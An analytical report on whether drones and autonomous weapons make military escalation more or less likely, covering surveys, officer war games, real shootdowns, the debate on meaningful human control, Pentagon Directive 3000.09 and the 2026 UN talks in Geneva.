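| Retaliating for a lost aircraft | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

The report's figures for sending the aircraft are probably wrong. The report gives a gap of 10 points on sending and 27 on shooting down, but its text calls the gap on shooting down "much smaller". It also calls the 10-point gap statistically significant, but with about 130 people in each half, a gap would have to be around 12 points to pass the usual test. AFCEA's gaps of 32 points on sending and 13 on shooting down fit the report's description much better. So the survey is good evidence that people are more willing to risk a drone, but poor evidence of how much more. The result on retaliation is more reliable, because both sources show a gap of more than 40 points.

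The experts, both American and foreign, answered much as the American public did. The Indian respondents were also more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft, but whether an aircraft had a crew made no significant difference to their views on shooting it down or on retaliating. They were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the long conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir has made such clashes more familiar. If so, drones may do the least to calm crises in the places where crises are most likely.

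Another result bears on FitzGerald's 2014 complaint that people were confusing a technology with a policy. Respondents who approved of American drone strikes on terrorists were more willing to send aircraft into the disputed territory, and the effect was about twice as large when the aircraft were drones. These results control for how hawkish respondents were in general. Since a territorial dispute has nothing to do with counterterrorism, people seem to have carried their opinion of the policy over to the machine.

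Horowitz and colleagues concluded that the spread of drones may bring more incursions and shootdowns, but that these may not escalate to attacks on crewed aircraft. Their conclusion supports FitzGerald's remark about incentives and adds a reassurance he hadn't offered in 2014.

The survey has limits. Mechanical Turk users are younger and more liberal than the general population, and the experts chose to take part. Respondents judged a hypothetical case alone, with nothing at stake. Nobody surveyed the Chinese or Japanese public, whose reactions would matter most around the Senkakus. The questions concerned contested airspace between states, so the results can't show whether drones made the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen more likely.

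### War games with officers

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, put a similar question to people closer to the decision. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes a crisis in which a fictional country, Katunia, shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board.

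None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the other teams did. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel on one of the other teams, told of the four deaths, said "The gloves are off". The drone teams still wanted to respond, because they feared that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks. Their proposals included a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later drone flights and a show of force near the border.

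Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, and the players were American military personnel rather than elected leaders. The scenario with a crewed plane also always included four deaths, so the effects of the aircraft and the deaths can't be separated. Lin-Greenberg addressed this in a survey of 158 US military officers, in which the pilot sometimes died and sometimes survived. Even when the pilot survived, the officers chose harsher responses than they did for a drone.

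In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he calls part of this a "moral hazard", because leaders who think losing a drone matters little may enter more confrontations. Lin-Greenberg makes the same point about incentives as FitzGerald, but with better evidence.

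Whether drones make the world safer depends on how many more confrontations they cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each would escalate, the total risk would still rise by half. The experiments measure what people say they would do in a single crisis, and nobody has good figures for how many extra crises drones cause.

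### What has happened after real shootdowns

The clearest comparison comes from Turkey in 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Iran tested the pattern with a much more expensive drone on 20 June 2019, when it shot down an American Global Hawk worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) notes that tensions were already high and that the incident could have started a wider war. President Trump called off an airstrike at the last minute, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump explained, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

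Israel is the main counterexample. In early 2018 it shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace. According to CSIS, it then attacked 12 related targets in Syria with a force that included crewed aircraft, one of which crashed on the way back. Israel escalated after another country's drone entered its airspace. The war games tested only how a country reacts to losing its own drone, so they did not cover this route to a wider conflict.

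Recent incidents on NATO's border fit the survey's finding that people are more willing to shoot at a drone. MIT News reports that when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, whereas its members typically do try to shoot down Russian drones. In November 2026, however, Poland's military authorized the shootdown of a Russian drone but held fire as it turned east, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*.

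Some of the intruding drones aren't hostile. One night that same month, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian attacks on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). None of these incidents has led to fighting between NATO and Russia, but neither the survey nor the war games considered stray drones from a friendly country.

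They also did not consider drones that choose their own targets, which people may judge more harshly. MIT Better World's *Of Arms and Algorithms* describes other work in which Lin-Greenberg found that security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI error killed their troops than when a human analyst's error did. He thinks they may have been angry that the rival had left a life-or-death decision to a machine.

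## Where did he want humans to decide, and did Scharre and Horowitz agree?

On the 2014 panel, FitzGerald did not say where he wanted humans to decide. According to the Carnegie Council transcript, he raised "issues of human accountability" and asked what part a person should play in an attack: pulling the trigger, working out what the target is, or being "represented in the code" that runs the weapon. A year later, Scharre and Horowitz said much more about what a person must know before an attack, but they also left open where in the process that person should be.

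### One strike, three places for a human

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden in a town, but the strike hits a well-drilling truck and kills its crew.

If a human makes the decision to fire, an operator might watch video from a drone, mistake a truck for a launcher and fire. The operator decides seconds before the missile leaves and is responsible for the mistake, perhaps together with the officer who ordered the strike.

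If the human develops the target, analysts spend hours or days studying satellite images and intercepted calls, and a commander approves an attack on one particular vehicle. The weapon may then fly there with nobody watching, as a cruise missile does, but it isn't autonomous, because people chose what it would hit. The analysts and the commander are responsible for a mistake.

If human judgment enters only through the code, engineers decided months or years earlier which sensor readings count as a launcher. A commander sends the autonomous weapon to search the town, and it attacks whatever matches, though nobody ever looked at the truck. The commander can point out that the weapon passed its tests, the engineers can reply that nobody told them about drilling rigs, and possibly no one is held responsible for the attack.

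An ordinary drone strike can involve all three, although FitzGerald's questions make them sound like alternatives. An operator may fire a software-guided missile at a target that analysts found. So a finger on the trigger may not mean much if the person is only confirming what a machine proposed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this danger at a hearing in Washington in September.

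In 2025, FitzGerald commented on his company's ship software, which flags odd contacts for the crew to check. His comments suggest that he wants people involved while a crew is still working out what a target is, but he was describing a product and didn't say that weapons must work this way.

### What he did argue

FitzGerald was clearer that the debate should happen before weapons are deployed. He told the panel that militaries usually deploy a weapon first, "and then we go, 'Actually, I wish we hadn't done that.'" He thought people in 2014 were wasting a rare chance to talk beforehand by mixing a little technology with a little current policy and a general sense that "we shouldn't do this stuff".

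He also thought the military neglected ethics, which he called "the challenge for our time on this issue". He said that working out values and concepts of operation (plans for how forces would use a weapon) cost far less than the billions spent on research and development, yet didn't get done. As a think-tank director, he had an obvious interest in saying this, but he was surely right about the relative cost.

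He made his remark about American values when answering a question about the Geneva Conventions. He asked what advantage the United States would have left if everyone had advanced technology. He thought that "the values piece actually counts", and that holding on to American ideals was both right and strategically smart. He didn't say which values he meant or how they would help win a war. He also didn't discuss the harder case, where restraint puts American forces at a disadvantage, for instance if their crews wait for a person's approval and the enemy's weapons don't.

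The questioner had asked whether the Conventions needed an additional protocol now that armed groups and hostile countries could get advanced technology. "I don't think there's an easy fix," FitzGerald said, adding that an extra subsection would not be enough. He thought existing law was not set up for "super-empowered individuals", and that researchers could help most by working out the ethics, policy and law. Colonel Mahaney agreed that some of the rules needed a review, even if the review left them unchanged. Neither man was talking about a treaty on autonomous weapons, so FitzGerald's answer is poor evidence that he would have opposed one.

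### The munition that an operator can call off

FitzGerald came closest to judging a particular weapon when Mahaney described the miniature armed drone whose strike a soldier can call off. The drone is a loitering munition, meaning it can circle before it strikes, and Mahaney compared it to a "flying shotgun shell". It would replace the mortar, whose shells nobody can stop in flight, and spare troops from calling in a plane with a 500-pound bomb.

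FitzGerald agreed, but he acknowledged the weapon's dangers. "It's like a kamikaze," he said. "That sounds terrible." He also thought it was "far more precise", and said it was very hard to weigh those two points "in a charged environment".

The comparison with a mortar is persuasive, but the soldier can call off the attack only while the radio link works. The argument from precision is weaker for newer drones that continue on their own when an enemy jams the link, because nobody can call them off if a child runs out.

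### What he told NPR in 2016

FitzGerald spoke to NPR about piloted drones, not weapons that choose their own targets. WRVO carries the story as *The Rise Of The Drone, And The Thorny Questions That Have Followed*. It begins at an Air Force base in New Mexico where students practise drone strikes, then turns to the first armed Predator strike, in Afghanistan in October 2001. Air Force generals were watching the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on a video feed when a missile hit an empty truck outside the building. A person had fired the missile, but the generals did not know who, because the CIA had taken control of the drone without their knowledge.

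In 2016 the CIA was still flying secret drone strikes outside the war zones. FitzGerald said that dozens of other countries were turning to drones and could use them just as secretly, so the United States should set clear and open guidelines as a model. He wanted to move the strikes to the Defense Department as far as possible, which he thought "would send a much better message to the international community". Asked whether the Pentagon should run them exclusively, he said, "I think that would be a more helpful approach."

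FitzGerald's definite answer here was about which institution should be in charge. Dave Deptula, one of the generals who had watched the 2001 strike, told NPR that the congressional intelligence committees already examined the CIA's programme carefully. Deptula called the worry about secret drones in other countries "ridiculous".

### Scharre and Horowitz on "meaningful human control"

In 2013 Article 36, a campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the human involvement that it thought every attack required. The phrase caught on at the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, although nobody had agreed on what it meant. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Their primer came out of a CNAS project on "ethical autonomy" that FitzGerald's technology programme ran jointly with Scharre's initiative, but FitzGerald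 was not an author.

The primer does not formally define an autonomous weapon, but in passing it describes one that "selects and engages targets on its own", which fits the usual definition. Horowitz and Scharre then give an example of a person who fires a weapon without having control. The person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but has control because the pilot uses that information to judge whether the attack is lawful and sensible.

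From cases like these they drew three requirements:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and its operators have the training to control it effectively.

None of this requires a person to approve each target. At least 30 countries had defences that, like Aegis, could fire by themselves. Horowitz and Scharre counted these as under human control because people set the rules, switch the systems on and can switch them off. Such supervision can fail, as it did in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The primer cites this as a real example of an error for which perhaps no human would be responsible.

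Horowitz and Scharre thought some campaigners had set the standard far too high. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop any attack quickly. They answered that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Such a rule would outlaw weapons that armies have used for centuries, and it wouldn't identify what is new about autonomy. Their objection to that wording is a good one, but it doesn't count against every possible ban.

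Near the end of their paper, Scharre and Horowitz ask whether control belongs with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, with the one who orders a particular attack, or in the design of the weapon. They call this an "important outstanding issue", and it is close to the question FitzGerald had asked.

### How the three positions compare

In April 2016 Scharre spoke for CNAS at the UN talks in Geneva. The think tank's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) calls continued human involvement in lethal force "essential". It says people need sufficient time as well as the sufficient information the primer required, and must be able to decide when an attack should stop. Scharre wanted limits on autonomy so that a failure could not become a catastrophe, but he did not ask for someone to watch every weapon in real time.

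| | FitzGerald | Scharre | Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | None; he said only that piloted drones are not killer robots | Selects and engages targets on its own (2015, with Horowitz) | The same (2015, with Scharre) |
| Required human role | Asked the question but did not answer it | An informed decision, with enough time to make it (2016) | An informed decision (2015) |
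| Accidents | Silent, beyond naming accountability as an issue | Limit autonomy so that failures stay small (2016) | Test weapons and train operators (2015) |
| A ban | Silent on the panel and to NPR | Against bans that rest on the limits of today's technology (2016) | No position in the primer |

FitzGerald therefore didn't disagree with his colleagues on any point in the table, but he didn't endorse their answers either. *Game Changers*, the 2013 report he wrote with two other colleagues, raised the possibility that militaries might need fully autonomous combat missions, without recommending them. The 2017 drone study was about aircraft with and without crews, so co-writing it with Scharre and Horowitz doesn't show what he thought about machines choosing targets. Scharre's and Horowitz's positions in the table are about a decade old and predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, and either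 man may have changed his mind.

### The case for a ban

Campaigners worry first about accountability, because a machine can't stand trial for an unlawful killing as a soldier can. Horowitz and Scharre reply that the commander who sends the weapon is still accountable, as commanders already are for attacks in which they don't pull the trigger. That answer works if the commander was reckless, but less well if the weapon passed its tests, the commander used it as intended, and it still killed the wrong people.

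Ordinary bombs also go astray without anyone going to prison, so this gap is not entirely new. But a broken guidance kit makes one bomb miss its target, while faulty recognition software could lead to attacks on many wrong targets before anybody notices. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this danger, and also that militaries could accept it because they want an advantage.

Scharre's main reply to calls for a ban was that technology changes. In Geneva he suggested that the sensors that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. He said only "perhaps", but he didn't want to rule it out in advance. This is a strong answer to people who want a ban because today's machines make too many mistakes.

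It does not answer the moral objection. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, was among those who argued that people should weigh civilian lives against military gain even if a machine could do it lawfully. Better sensors would not resolve that objection. Scharre seems to have taken it seriously, because he asked the delegates what role they would still want for humans "if we had all the technology we could imagine". He did not tell them his own answer.

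Much of the practical dispute is about what counts as one attack. Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack, but accepted that one attack could include several targets. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy three tanks in a field that analysts have just studied, most people would probably call that one attack. If the weapon searches a whole district for hours and hits whatever resembles a tank, the commander may know almost nothing about the later targets. A treaty could allow the first use and forbid the second, with an exception for ship defences, but its drafters would have to define the boundary between them.

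FitzGerald forecast that autonomous systems were "a done deal," but he didn't conclude that a ban would be pointless. A treaty can restrict how armies use a technology even if it can't stop them from acquiring it.

### The Pentagon's rules

The wording of American policy is looser than the campaigners'. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person may exercise that judgment before the launch.

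Much of the directive deals with what FitzGerald called the human in the code. Weapons need built-in safeties, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, limits on how long they operate, and controls a trained operator can understand. Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories, before development and again before fielding.

Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons while he worked at the Pentagon, and Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the department revised it. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and kept the standard of human judgment. It also clarified which weapons need the senior review, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy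 change" and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. He added that it does not cover early scientific research.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes an official who said in August 2023 that the process had started but was too secret to discuss. Putting the Pentagon in charge, as FitzGerald had recommended for drone strikes, evidently doesn't guarantee the openness he wanted.

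In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked in a letter published by his office how the Pentagon would protect troops and civilians under a rushed revision. He objected to any change that would shorten testing, weaken safeguards or leave less room for human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

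On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A good rule on human judgment helps only if the people building the weapons follow it, and between the announcement and the memo, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

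### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. Partway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that it had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

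Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On 21 November the countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are still undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the new target. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

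FitzGerald wanted the debate to come before the weapons, and the talks began only three months after he said so. But more than twelve years later they have produced no binding rule, and activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts.
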